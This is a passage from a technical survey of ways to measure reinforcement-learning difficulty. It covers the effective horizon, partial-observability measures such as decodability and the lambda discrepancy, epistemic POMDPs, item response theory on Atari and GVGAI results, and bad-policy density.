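| GORP's results | 0.79 / 0.65 | 7.3 / 11 | 0.77 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.94 |

The effective horizon predicts which environments are harder for one deep algorithm about as well as the other algorithm's results do, even though computing it doesn't require training a network. The planning window has the second-highest correlation, but it is usually off by a factor of about 100,000. The state-count bound is closer than the effective horizon in absolute terms, but it does little to distinguish harder environments from easier ones.

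The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than the rank correlations. DQN solved 75% of the environments, so predicting success every time would score 0.75. The effective horizon scored 0.86 for DQN, only 0.01 more than two older bounds. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose each cut-off using the same results they used to measure its accuracy.

In BRIDGE, difficulty can also vary widely between levels of the same game. Two of the three Procgen maze levels labelled "easy" have a bound of 1.3 on the effective horizon, and the third has 14.2. These bounds correspond to about 16,000 and 3 × 10¹⁶ steps. The one "hard" CoinRun level has a bound of 2.3, lower than any of the three easy ones (3.6 to 5.0). These levels last only ten actions of eight frames each, so the comparison is weak evidence about full games, but a game's difficulty label is clearly a poor guide to how hard an agent will find a particular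 level.

The bound doesn't rise steadily with episode length either. In *Freeway*, it goes from 4.3 for 10 steps to 9.1 for 70, then jumps to 55.4 for 100 and falls to 30.3 for 200. In *Breakout*, it rises from 4.1 for 10 steps to 114.9 for 200. Some of the jumps may come from loose bounds, but episode length alone would not have predicted this pattern.

### Changing the reward or the starting policy

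A useful measure should also predict what happens when a researcher makes an environment easier. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this with reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress without changing the optimal policy. They made 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid environments, with extra rewards for getting closer to the goal, opening doors or picking up objects. They compared the predicted change in sample complexity with the actual change.

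For PPO, the effective horizon's predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual changes, compared with 0.20 for the planning window's. For DQN, the planning window did better, with 0.70 compared with 0.35 for the effective horizon. The other three bounds don't depend on the reward, so they predict no change.

Predicting that shaping would not change the number of steps was still the most accurate option in absolute terms. That prediction was typically off by a factor of 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN, compared with 2.4 and 12 for the effective horizon. So in half of the PPO cases, shaping changed the number of steps by no more than a factor of 1.3. The comparison left out environments that the agent could solve only with shaping or only without it, and shaping may matter most in those.

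They ran a similar test in 82 environments where PPO started from a pretrained policy. For Atari, this policy was trained on recordings of human players, and for Procgen, on other levels of the same game. To predict the effect of pretraining, they recalculated H with this policy in place of random play. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.57, compared with −0.36 when the covering length was used. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.7, and predicting no change would again have been slightly more accurate, with a typical error of a factor of 2.2. The effective horizon therefore gives some indication of which changes will help most, but a poor estimate of how much they will help.

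### Environments with randomness

GORP depends on getting back to exactly the same state each time it repeats a sequence of actions. In an environment with randomness, it may never see a state twice, and a fixed list of actions no longer works. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, redefined the measure without reference to GORP. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and write Δₖ for the smallest gap in Qᵏ between the best action and the next best in any state. The stochastic effective horizon is the smallest value, over all k, of

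H̄ₖ = k + log_A(1/Δₖ²)

For the short corridor, this is 10 when the coin is the only reward and about 7.6 with a point per step. Randomly flashing lights would not change either number, since they affect neither the rewards nor the gaps.

They also replaced GORP with an algorithm called SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning). To choose actions for step i, SQIRL collects m episodes by following the policy it has already fixed for the earlier steps and playing randomly from step i onwards. It then uses regression to fit a function that predicts the return from taking a given action in a given state and playing randomly afterwards. If k is greater than 1, it works backwards for k − 1 steps, each time fitting a new function to the reward plus the best value predicted for the next state. It then fixes the policy for step i and moves on to the next step.

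SQIRL separates exploration from learning. In PPO and DQN, what the network has learned affects which data it gets next, and this feedback is hard to analyse. SQIRL gathers its data for each timestep before fitting anything to them, so the regression only has to predict well on new examples from the same distribution, which neural networks usually do. The number of steps SQIRL needs grows exponentially only with H̄ₖ, not with the full episode length. For tabular agents, the bound also includes the number of states, so the lights would make it larger. For other agents, a measure of the fitted functions' complexity replaces the state count.

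To test this, they gave every BRIDGE environment "sticky" actions, with a 25% chance at each step that the previous action would be repeated. In more than half of these versions, acting greedily on the random policy's values still earned at least 95% of the best possible return. PPO solved 96 of the 155 environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved none of the environments where both PPO and DQN failed. The rank correlation in sample complexity was 0.83 between SQIRL and PPO, 0.56 between SQIRL and DQN, and 0.48 between PPO and DQN. In full-length Atari games, SQIRL scored higher than both PPO and DQN in three of six games and lower than both in two.

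These results support the explanation that deep agents succeed where shallow search followed by random play would be enough. They are weaker evidence that one could calculate H̄ in advance to predict performance, because the correlations compare algorithms. Laidlaw and colleagues also searched for the best k and m separately in each environment and tuned PPO and DQN only slightly. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding deep reinforcement learning and do not claim it is as practical as PPO or DQN.

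### Pong and the reuse of skills

The largest gap in the theory is generalization. In a version of *Pong* limited to 30 steps, or 15 seconds of play, the effective horizon predicts that an agent needs about 5 billion steps to learn. GORP needed more than 80 million. PPO and DQN both found an optimal policy in under 500,000, so the prediction was about 10,000 times too high for them. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that the networks learn to hit the ball once and reuse the skill in each round, whereas the effective horizon treats every time step as a separate problem.

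H also doesn't depend on what the agent sees, so, like the tabular measures, it can't explain why DQN solved a small frozen lake task when given numbers but failed when given pictures.

BRIDGE can't show whether H predicts performance on unseen levels, because it treats each level as a separate environment and scores the agent on the level it trained on. Laidlaw and colleagues chose deterministic environments partly to avoid the question of generalization, since an agent can solve them by learning a fixed sequence of actions. A strong correlation with H in BRIDGE is therefore evidence about how hard an environment is to learn, but it is of little use for predicting whether an agent trained on CoinRun has learned to go to the coin or to the end of the level.

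The bounds are also hard to calculate in practice because they require a complete table of the environment. Laidlaw and colleagues left out games with more than 100 million states. Building and analysing the tables took from less than a minute to about five days per environment, on up to 128 processor threads. They could not compute H for full-length Atari games, so they compared GORP's scores with those of two deep agents, PPO and DQN, in deterministic versions of seven games. GORP beat both agents in two games and at least one of them in another three. This suggests that shallow search also works in longer games, but the comparison doesn't measure how difficult those games are.

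### Environments chosen for a long horizon

BRIDGE consists of existing benchmarks, so the correlations could partly reflect which games researchers use. *The Effective Horizon Challenge* (Laidlaw, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) puts together 43 environments with much longer effective horizons than earlier benchmarks. They otherwise look easy, with few states, short episodes, shaped rewards and no randomness. PPO found an optimal policy in 8 of them (19%) and DQN in 12 (28%), compared with 61% and 75% in BRIDGE.

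This is some of the best evidence for the measure, because a researcher who counted states or steps would have expected these environments to be easy. It also shows that a small environment can be a demanding test of a learning algorithm. The result doesn't show how well H ranks the environments within the new set, or whether an algorithm that explores systematically would find them hard. R-MAX, for example, might solve many of them quickly because they have so few states.

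Work on language-model agents has mostly used a simpler measure, the number of steps. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) reports that longer tasks are harder to train on because the agent has more chances to make mistakes and it is less clear which decisions led to success. Training became more stable when the agent could use actions that bundle several steps together, or when the researchers broke the task into subgoals. The effective horizon can explain why both changes helped. If each action in the short corridor moved the agent two cells, it would need five correct choices instead of ten, and H would fall from about 10 to about 5. But the tasks included web navigation, where nobody can list all the states, so counting steps is much easier than calculating H.

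## How much is hidden from the agent, and does that make the task harder?

The corridor's effective horizon is the same whether or not the agent can see the coin, but an agent that can't see it may have to guess which way to go. Hidden information therefore needs its own measure. Measuring it is difficult because a low score on a task with hidden information can have other causes, and because an agent can lack information it needs even when it sees the whole state.

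### Why hidden information calls for memory

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP with a set of observations and a rule that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent receives the observation instead of the state. Several states can produce the same observation, so the agent may need earlier observations to tell them apart.

The standard small example is the T-maze. The agent starts in a blue or red cell at one end of a hallway and walks to a junction at the other end. The reward is up from the junction if the first cell was blue and down if it was red. The junction looks the same either way, so an agent without memory turns the correct way half the time, while an agent that remembers the colour always does.

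An agent could base each action on its whole history of observations and actions, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. It could instead track its belief, the probability of each state given that history. The belief contains all the relevant information, but *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) explains that a sufficiently fine grid of possible beliefs is also exponentially large. Deep agents mostly use a recurrent neural network, which passes a summary of the past from each step to the next and learns what to keep in it.

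### The worst case, and a class that is easier

*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) reviews how hard POMDPs can be. Even with a complete description of the environment, finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete, so there is probably no efficient general method. Finding the best policy that uses no memory is NP-hard. An agent that has to learn by trial and error may need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with episode length.

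Their example of the last problem is a combination lock. At each step the lock is in a good or a bad state, and only one action keeps it good. After one wrong action it stays bad, and the agent gets a reward only if the lock is still good at the end. Until then, all the observations are identical. With two actions and ten moves, the agent may have to try most of the 1,024 sequences. If it could see the state, it would learn from each failure which move was wrong, so it would know the combination after at most ten failures. The number of states doesn't reflect this difficulty, because there are only two at each step. The effective horizon doesn't reflect it either, because random play opens the lock equally rarely whether or not the state is visible. Hiding the state most hurts agents that explore systematically.

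The lock is hard to learn because its observations carry no information about the state. Liu and colleagues define a class of POMDPs that excludes such cases. Let O be the matrix whose entries are the probabilities of each observation in each state. A POMDP is weakly revealing if, at every step,

σ_S(O) ≥ c > 0

Here S is the number of states and σ_S is the S-th largest singular value of the matrix. σ_S is above zero only if every two different beliefs about the state lead to different distributions of observations. For example, suppose the coin in the corridor is invisible but an arrow points to the correct end with probability 0.75 at each step. Then c is 0.5, whereas it would be 1 for a perfect arrow and 0 for a random one.

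Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps every model of the environment that fits its experience nearly as well as the best one, then follows the best policy for whichever of these models allows the highest expected reward. In a weakly revealing POMDP, the number of episodes it needs grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and observations, the episode length, and 1/c. If it takes m observations in a row to reveal the state, the number also grows exponentially with m. Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on 1/c or on m. Even when their algorithm needs few episodes, its planning may take an exponential amount of computation.

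Other work has reduced the computation needed for planning. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) showed that a near-optimal policy has a description of only quasipolynomial size (more than polynomial, but far less than exponential) under a similar condition called observability. This condition requires that the distributions of observations for any two beliefs differ by at least a fixed fraction of the difference between the beliefs. Dobson and colleagues proved that calculating the largest such fraction is NP-hard in the worst case, so the fraction is awkward to use as a measure.

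They propose decodability instead. An environment is ρ-decodable if some rule can guess the state correctly from a single observation with probability at least ρ, whatever the state. For the arrow, ρ is 0.75. If ρ is 0.5, the probability of ten wrong guesses in a row is at most 1 in 1,024, so the planner can rely mainly on recent history. A standard optimization method calculates the largest ρ in polynomial time, and planning takes quasipolynomial time for any fixed ρ.

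Decodability measures how hard planning is, which can be very different from how hard learning is. The combination lock has a ρ of 0.5, because guessing at random between two states is right half the time. Someone who knows the combination can plan immediately, but an agent that has to discover it still needs exponentially many episodes.

None of these constants measures how much reward an agent loses because of what it can't see. With the arrow in the ordinary corridor, the agent has to commit to a direction after a single reading, so its best possible average return is 0.75. If it had 12 steps instead of 10, it could recover from one step in the wrong direction and use up to three readings, and its best average return would rise to 0.84, even though the arrow would be no more informative.

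### What the missing information is worth

A more direct approach is to train one agent with less information about the state and another with more, then compare their scores. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls an environment memory-improvable if the scores differ when all else is equal.

We can work out the gap in the corridor without training anything. Suppose the agent sees its own cell and the number of steps left, but not the coin. On the training level, where the coin is always on the right, it can go right every time and get 1.0, the same as an agent that sees the coin, so the gap is zero. If the coin is equally likely to be at either end, the best return is 1.0 if the agent sees the coin and 0.5 if it doesn't. The gap therefore depends on the distribution of levels as well as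 on what the agent sees, and it can be zero in training but large in testing.

Memory can't close this gap, because nothing the agent sees before the last step depends on where the coin is. Tao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of better-informed agent for such cases. In their version of *Battleship*, the ordinary agent learns only whether its last shot hit a ship. A "perfect memory" agent sees a grid of all its earlier hits and misses, and a fully informed agent also sees the ships. An agent that learns to use its memory well should match the perfect-memory agent, but it usually can't match one that sees the ships. In the corridor with the hidden coin, full information raises the agent's average score by 0.5, while perfect memory doesn't raise it at all.

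### The POBAX experiments

Tao and colleagues built a benchmark, POBAX, from environments that have such a gap. They first looked at what else affects scores on popular tests of partial observability. In masked control tasks, an agent moves a simulated body, such as a four-legged "Ant" or a two-legged "Walker", and sees only the positions or only the velocities of its parts. They compared three agents over 30 training runs each: a memoryless agent with some features hidden, a memoryless agent with all the features, and a recurrent agent with some features hidden.

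In most of these tasks, including Ant and Walker with only positions visible, the recurrent agent that saw some of the features beat the memoryless agent that saw all of them. Memory alone can't explain this, because the full set of features already contains everything that matters about the past. The recurrent agent also had a different kind of network, which probably learned the control problem better. When Tao and colleagues later used two of the velocity-only tasks in their benchmark, they gave the agent that saw all the features a recurrent network too, because it performed better that way.

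A memoryless agent's poor score on a masked control task therefore doesn't show that hidden information makes the task hard, since the same agent might do almost as badly with everything visible. To find out, we would have to change the information while keeping the network the same. Tao and colleagues also found that scores in the velocity-only Walker rose as they widened the network from 32 to 256 units per layer. In a maze, running more copies of the environment in parallel generally improved scores, even with the same total number of steps.

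The benchmark covers several kinds of hidden information, such as objects the agent has to track, views blocked by walls, unknown locations and missing velocities. Tao and colleagues tested three algorithms with memory. All three did better than memoryless agents with the same observations and worse than agents with more information. We would expect this if hidden information is part of the difficulty. But Tao and colleagues chose the environments and recommended settings to produce such a gap, so the result doesn't show how common these gaps are in other benchmarks.

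The better-informed agents also vary between environments, so the sizes of the gaps can't be compared across them. In *Battleship*, the upper limit comes from a hand-programmed strategy, and in *Crafter*, a survival game, it comes from a transformer that can see its inventory. Whether there is a gap at all can depend on tuning. Results from an earlier benchmark suggested that memory doesn't help in *Battleship*, and Tao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in settings and testing methods.

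*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) similarly uses a fully visible and a partly hidden version of each environment. It warns that comparing returns across different partially observable tasks mixes the effects of memory with those of observation size, model settings and general difficulty. Comparing two versions of the same environment removes some of these differences, although the choice of network can still affect the result.

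### The lambda discrepancy

Comparing agents requires someone to supply the missing information. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland et al., 2024) proposes a measure that needs only a single agent's observations, actions and rewards. It compares two ways of estimating the return the agent can expect after an observation.

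Monte Carlo estimation averages the returns that actually followed the observation. One-step temporal difference learning, or TD(0), instead adds the next reward to the estimated value of the next observation. This shortcut assumes that the next observation contains everything relevant about the past. A setting called λ mixes the two methods, with λ = 0 for TD(0) and λ = 1 for Monte Carlo. If observations are complete, both methods settle on the same values. The lambda discrepancy is the typical difference between them:

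Λ = √E[ (Q₁(o, a) − Q₀(o, a))² ]

Q₁ and Q₀ are the Monte Carlo and TD(0) values of action a after observation o. The average is over the observations and actions that occur under the agent's policy. Any two values of λ will work, but they should be far apart.

Suppose a T-maze gives a reward of 1 for the correct turn and 0 for the wrong one, and an agent turns up two-thirds of the time whatever the colour. Its average return is 2/3 after a blue start and 1/3 after a red start. Monte Carlo estimation recovers both values. TD(0) gives both starts the value of the next hallway cell, which looks the same after either colour and has an average return of 1/2. The two methods' estimates therefore differ by 1/6 at each start and agree everywhere else. If the agent turned up exactly half the time, the discrepancy would be zero.

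Allen and colleagues prove that such coincidences are rare. If any policy in an environment has a discrepancy above zero, almost every policy does. In T-mazes, the discrepancy grew as they made cells harder to tell apart.

The size of Λ is still a poor measure of difficulty. In the example, only the first observation of each episode contributes to the average. With 10 steps per episode, Λ is (1/6)/√10, or about 0.05. With 100 steps, it falls to about 0.02, even though the agent has to remember the colour ten times as long. Allen and colleagues avoid this distortion in their own T-maze test by using the largest difference instead of the average.

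In some environments, the discrepancy is zero for every policy even though the agent needs memory. In Allen and colleagues' Parity Check, the agent sees one colour (red or blue), then another (pink or cyan), and then has to go up if the two match (red with pink, or blue with cyan) and down if they don't. Neither colour alone indicates which way to go, so the expected return after every observation is zero by both methods. Adding one bit of memory with random rules for updating it almost always breaks the symmetry and produces a discrepancy. In an ordinary MDP, the discrepancy would stay at zero even with the added memory.

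The corridor shows how the two measures differ. In the first three rows of the table, the agent always sees its own cell and the number of steps left.

| Environment | Best return with full state | Best return with memory | Best return without memory | Lambda discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin hidden, always on the right | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Coin hidden, at either end | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
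| Coin at either end, visible only at the start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Above 0 for almost every policy |
| T-maze | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Above 0 for almost every policy |

When the coin is hidden at either end, the past doesn't help predict the reward, so the discrepancy is zero. To the agent, this is an ordinary MDP with a random reward. When the coin is visible only at the start, the past helps predict the reward, but the agent doesn't need memory. It can take its first step towards the coin and then keep moving away from the middle, because its position shows which side the coin was on. The T-maze is the only example where hidden information makes memory necessary.

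The strongest evidence for the lambda discrepancy comes from using it in training. Allen and colleagues trained recurrent PPO agents with an extra penalty on the discrepancy, which trains the network to remember whatever makes the two estimates agree. These agents did significantly better than ordinary recurrent ones in *Battleship*, a partially observable *Pac-Man* and two sizes of RockSample, in which a rover has to find out which rocks are worth collecting. In the larger RockSample, ordinary agents learned to leave at once for a small reward and never improved. The results show that penalizing the discrepancy helps agents learn what to remember, but Allen and colleagues did not test whether the discrepancy predicts how many steps an agent needs.

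### Too few levels can act like hidden information

In the guessing game with pictures of clothing, nothing is hidden from the agent, but the training pictures don't determine how to classify new ones. Ghosh and colleagues argued in 2021 that such an agent is in the same position as one in a partially observable environment.

Their main example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training will favour the map, which is the better strategy there. But if the robot reads only 80% of the maps in new zoos correctly, it would do better there to look through the windows. The map shows exactly where the otters are, so nothing is hidden in the usual sense.

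Ghosh and colleagues formalize this as the epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" because the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge). Many environments are consistent with what happened on the training levels. At the start of each episode, we draw one of them at random, in proportion to its probability given the training evidence, and don't tell the agent which. If the probabilities are right, a policy's average return in this POMDP equals its expected return in testing.

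The best policy for new levels therefore generally needs memory, even if every level is fully visible. Suppose a picture is a shirt with probability 0.64 and a coat with probability 0.36. Episodes last up to 20 steps, so an agent that always guesses "shirt" makes 20 wrong guesses when the picture is a coat, and averages 7.2 wrong guesses per episode. An agent that guesses "shirt" first, remembers that guess, and switches to "coat" if it was wrong averages 0.36. The best policy without memory guesses at random, in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities (here 4 to 3), and averages 0.96.

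Making an agent act more randomly is not a reliable substitute. Ghosh and colleagues construct environments where the agent should act randomly only where it is uncertain, and where a fixed amount of randomness throughout is almost as bad as acting entirely at random.

Their practical method, LEEP, trains four policies with PPO, each on its own random sample of the training levels. Each policy is penalized for disagreeing with a combined policy. To form the combined policy, LEEP takes the highest probability that any of the four policies gives each action, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. If one policy puts 0.9 on "left" and another puts 0.9 on "right", the combined policy gives the two actions equal probability. Where all four agree, it acts as they do.

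With 200 training levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of three Procgen games (Maze, Heist and Dodgeball) and about the same on BigFish. With only 50 levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was below that of the random policy it started from, and LEEP avoided this. An ensemble without the penalty improved on PPO in Maze but did not match LEEP, so part of LEEP's gain there came from the penalty. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies are a crude stand-in for all the environments that fit the training evidence.

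### Exploring on new levels

*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) improved on LEEP's random choices by training a separate policy to visit as many different states as possible. On new levels, the agent follows an ensemble of reward-seeking policies when they agree and uses the exploration policy when they don't. With 200 training levels, it solved 74% of new Heist levels and 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% of new mazes for the best earlier method. This worked because exploring carried over to new levels much better than seeking the reward did. In Maze, the exploration score was 1.7% lower on new levels than on training levels, while the score of agents trained on the game's reward was 38.8% lower.

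In the same study, Zisselman and colleagues made the walls and goal of the maze invisible and trained a recurrent agent on 128 mazes. The agent solved 85% of these training mazes but did no better than a random policy on new ones. An agent with memory can get this result by bumping into walls until it recognizes which training maze it is in.

Hiding information from the people an agent learns from can also help it generalize. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people play Maze and Heist while seeing only the area around their character, then trained agents that saw the whole level to imitate them. These agents did better on new levels than agents that imitated players with a full view, who could head straight for the goal. Players with the restricted view took more steps (about 52 per maze instead of 29) and so produced more training data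 per game. This does not explain the difference, because agents trained on extra full-view games with the same total number of steps still overfitted.

The effect was larger on a real robot that had to fit pegs into holes. The robot learned from demonstrations with two shapes and was then tested on two new ones. It succeeded in 20% and 17% of attempts when the human operators had seen the hole, and in 100% and 96% when a mask had covered it. Heavy visual noise was less useful than the mask because the operators themselves often failed. In these imitation experiments, the agents always had full observations. The results show that the effect of hidden information depends on who lacks it and whether they can still solve the task by exploring.

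### When the goal is what the agent doesn't know

The epistemic POMDP also covers uncertainty about rewards, such as whether the visible corridor rewards reaching the coin or reaching the right-hand end. Suppose an agent considers both equally likely after training, then sees the coin at the left end. It can reach only one end in 10 steps, so its expected return is 0.5, the same as if the coin were hidden. With 30 steps, it could try one end and, if it got no reward, walk to the other. But an agent that learned only to go right in training has no reason to turn back.

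Hiding the coin can also remove the benefit of distinguishing levels. Even if the coin is on the left in half of the training levels, an agent that can't see it has no better policy than always going right.

In the Procgen experiments, agents became better at reaching a familiar goal in levels they hadn't seen. The intended goal was equally clear in training and testing, so we can't conclude from these results whether better exploration prevents goal misgeneralization.

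## Can difficulty be read off from which agents succeed?

Most of the measures so far start from a description of the environment, such as its states, rewards or observations. Item response theory (IRT) starts from a table of which agents succeeded at which tasks, so researchers can use it even when they cannot list the states. It comes from educational testing, where examiners want to know how hard each question is and how able each candidate is, but can see only which questions each candidate answered correctly.

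### The three models

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, apply IRT to AI by treating agents as the candidates and tasks as the questions. In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, each agent has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty b. The probability of success depends only on the difference between them:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

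An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Each additional unit of ability multiplies its odds of success by about 2.7.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, for each task:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A task's discrimination, a, is how sharply it separates agents whose ability is above its difficulty, b, from agents whose ability is below it. If a is large, agents slightly above b almost always succeed and agents slightly below it almost always fail. If a is near zero, ability hardly affects whether an agent succeeds.

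The three-parameter model adds c, the probability that even a very weak agent succeeds by luck:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

In the corridor with a coin hidden at one end or the other, an agent that always goes right succeeds half the time, so c would be 0.5. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo leave c out for video games, where they expect random play to score poorly.

### Three agents and three levels

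Suppose three agents each play three levels 20 times. The table shows how often they succeed and the values the one-parameter model gives.

| Level | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Total | Fitted difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 | 15 | 10 | 43 of 60 | −1.10 |
| Medium | 15 | 10 | 5 | 30 of 60 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | 5 | 2 | 17 of 60 | 1.10 |
| Fitted ability | 1.10 | 0 | −1.10 | | |

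Agent A's odds of success are 9 to 1 on the easy level, 3 to 1 on the medium level and 1 to 1 on the hard level. Each step up in difficulty divides the odds by three for every agent, and so does each step down in ability. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so neighbouring agents are 1.10 apart in ability and neighbouring levels are 1.10 apart in difficulty. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would change none of the probabilities, so we fix the zero point by setting the average ability to zero.

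With real data, we don't know the agents' abilities or the task parameters in advance. Birnbaum's method starts with a guess at the abilities, finds the task parameters that best fit the results, then holds those parameters fixed while it finds the best-fitting abilities, and repeats. If we base the first guess on each agent's overall success rate, agent A's ability starts at 0.93. The first round gives the easy level a difficulty of −1.05 and raises A's ability to 1.08. Further rounds bring A's ability to 1.10 and the level's difficulty to −1.10.

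Now suppose we replace the hard level with one where A succeeds 5 times, B 10 times and C 15 times. The total is 30 of 60, the same as for the medium level, so the one-parameter model gives both the same difficulty. The two-parameter model gives the medium level a discrimination of 1 and the new level a discrimination of −1. A negative discrimination means more able agents do worse. The level may be broken, it may reward something different from the other levels, or the more able agents may be competently pursuing a proxy goal, and the fit doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

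In these models, "ability" means whatever helps an agent succeed at most of the tasks in the table. If most of our levels were like the replacement, the same method would rank C as the most able agent. A level that every agent passes or every agent fails has no finite difficulty, because the fit always improves as we move the level further down the scale (if all pass) or up it (if all fail).

### Atari and General Video Game AI

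Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo fitted the two-parameter model to two sets of published results. One covered about 40 learning techniques, from about a dozen papers, on 49 Atari games. The other came from the 2015 General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI), in which programs play games that the programs' designers haven't seen. It covered 23 programs and 49 games, with five levels per game and five attempts per level.

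Each result was converted to a success or a failure. An Atari score counted as a success if it was at least as high as a human player's, and a GVGAI program succeeded if it had at least as many wins as losses. These thresholds affect what "difficult" means, since an Atari game can be rated hard partly because the human player was good at it.

Eight Atari games had to be dropped because the result was the same for every technique. All of the techniques beat the human score in *Krull*, and none reached it in the other seven games. One of those seven was *Montezuma's Revenge*, the standard example of a game that is hard to learn, so it got no difficulty value. Later exploration methods score far above human players in that game, so adding their results would give it a finite value.

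Of the 41 remaining Atari games, 37 had positive discrimination and 4 had negative discrimination. In GVGAI, the numbers were 148 and 6. Among games with positive discrimination, the hardest were *H.E.R.O.* on Atari and a level of *Ice and Fire* in GVGAI.

*Tennis* had the highest difficulty of any Atari game, 8.22, but a discrimination of −0.13. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo suggest this is because earning points takes elaborate play, but an agent can avoid a heavy defeat by never serving. The difficulty parameter means little without the discrimination. In the two-parameter formula, these values give an agent of ability 0 a 74% chance of success, so *Tennis* was not a game that most techniques failed.

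Some discrimination values were also extreme, reaching 58 for Atari and 123 for GVGAI. Values this high make the curve practically a step. With so few agents, they may only mean that the agents' results happened to split cleanly.

For ranking the agents, IRT added little, because ability and average score put them in almost the same order. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo therefore proposed another measure, generality, for whether an agent succeeds consistently up to some level of difficulty. They compare an ordinary pocket calculator, which fails only on numbers that are too long for it, with one that can multiply only even numbers. Generality is

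γ = 1 / Σₕ σ²(h)

where σ²(h) is the variance of the agent's scores on tasks of difficulty h. Suppose two agents each solve 10 of 20 tasks. One solves all ten easy tasks and none of the ten hard ones, so both variances are zero and its generality is infinite. The other solves five of each, so both variances are 0.25 and its generality is 2.

In both sets of results, more able agents had more uneven scores overall, but ability was almost uncorrelated with generality (−0.16 for Atari and −0.03 for GVGAI). Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo conclude that progress on these benchmarks did not come mainly from specializing in certain kinds of game. The evidence is only moderately strong because they had to sort a small number of games into coarse difficulty bands.

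### Generating levels of a chosen difficulty

In reinforcement learning, an agent's result is usually a return and not a pass or a fail. Tio and Varakantham (2023), in *Transferable Curricula through Difficulty Conditioned Generators*, adapt IRT to this by replacing the logistic curve with Φ, the cumulative normal distribution:

P(Z ≤ r) = Φ(θ − b)

Here Z is a standard normal variable and r is the return, rescaled so that 0 is average. An agent whose ability matches the level's difficulty is equally likely to score above or below average.

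PERM is a system with neural networks that infer a level's difficulty and an agent's ability from the level's settings and the agent's return. Another network produces settings for a level of a given difficulty. During training, PERM estimates the agent's ability after each episode and generates the next level with a difficulty equal to that ability.

In two test environments, the inferred abilities and difficulties together explained 100% and 98.6% of the variation in returns. These figures are much weaker evidence than they seem, because PERM inferred the abilities and difficulties from those same returns. The training results are better evidence. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft and PERM sets the gravity and wind, agents trained with PERM did better on test levels than agents trained on random levels or on levels chosen by two other methods. This was also true when Tio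 and Varakantham had fitted PERM in advance to a different agent's results. In BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground and the levels have eight settings, PERM only matched some of the other methods.

In *Training Reinforcement Learning Agents and Humans With Difficulty-Conditioned Generators*, Tio, Ho and Varakantham (2023) then used a difficulty scale from artificial agents to train people. They fitted PERM to 14,506 attempts by a learning agent at a jumping game, then used it to choose ten training levels for each human player. On a new level, these players needed 5.8 attempts on average, compared with 7.2 for players who had trained on random levels and 8.2 for players with no training. But PERM also gave its players harder levels on average, so the advantage may have come from harder practice rather than from matching the levels to each player's ability.

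### Untrained policies as the population

Running dozens of trained agents is expensive, so some measures use a population of policies that have learned nothing. Bad-policy density, which Abel, Allen and colleagues (2021) propose in *Bad-Policy Density*, is the share of all deterministic policies whose expected return from the start is no higher than a threshold τ:

BPD(τ) = (number of policies π with V^π(s₀) ≤ τ) / (number of policies)

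A deterministic policy for the corridor's training level assigns "left" or "right" to each cell. It reaches the coin only if it goes right in all ten cells from the middle onwards, so the density is 1,023/1,024 for 0 ≤ τ < 1. Picking policies at random would take 1,024 tries on average to find a good one. Abel and colleagues prove that the number of attempts for a similar procedure depends on the density and not on the number of states or actions.

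The choice of τ can determine whether a change appears to make an environment harder or easier. Suppose we add one irrelevant flashing light to the corridor and let the policy choose different actions when the light is on and off. Only about one policy in a million now reaches the coin every time, so the corridor looks much harder than before if we set τ just below 1. But 5.6% of policies reach the coin at least sometimes, so the corridor looks much easier than before if we set τ = 0.

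Abel and colleagues acknowledge that τ can be arbitrary. They also point out that reward shaping can make learning much easier without changing the density, and they prove that calculating the density is NP-hard.

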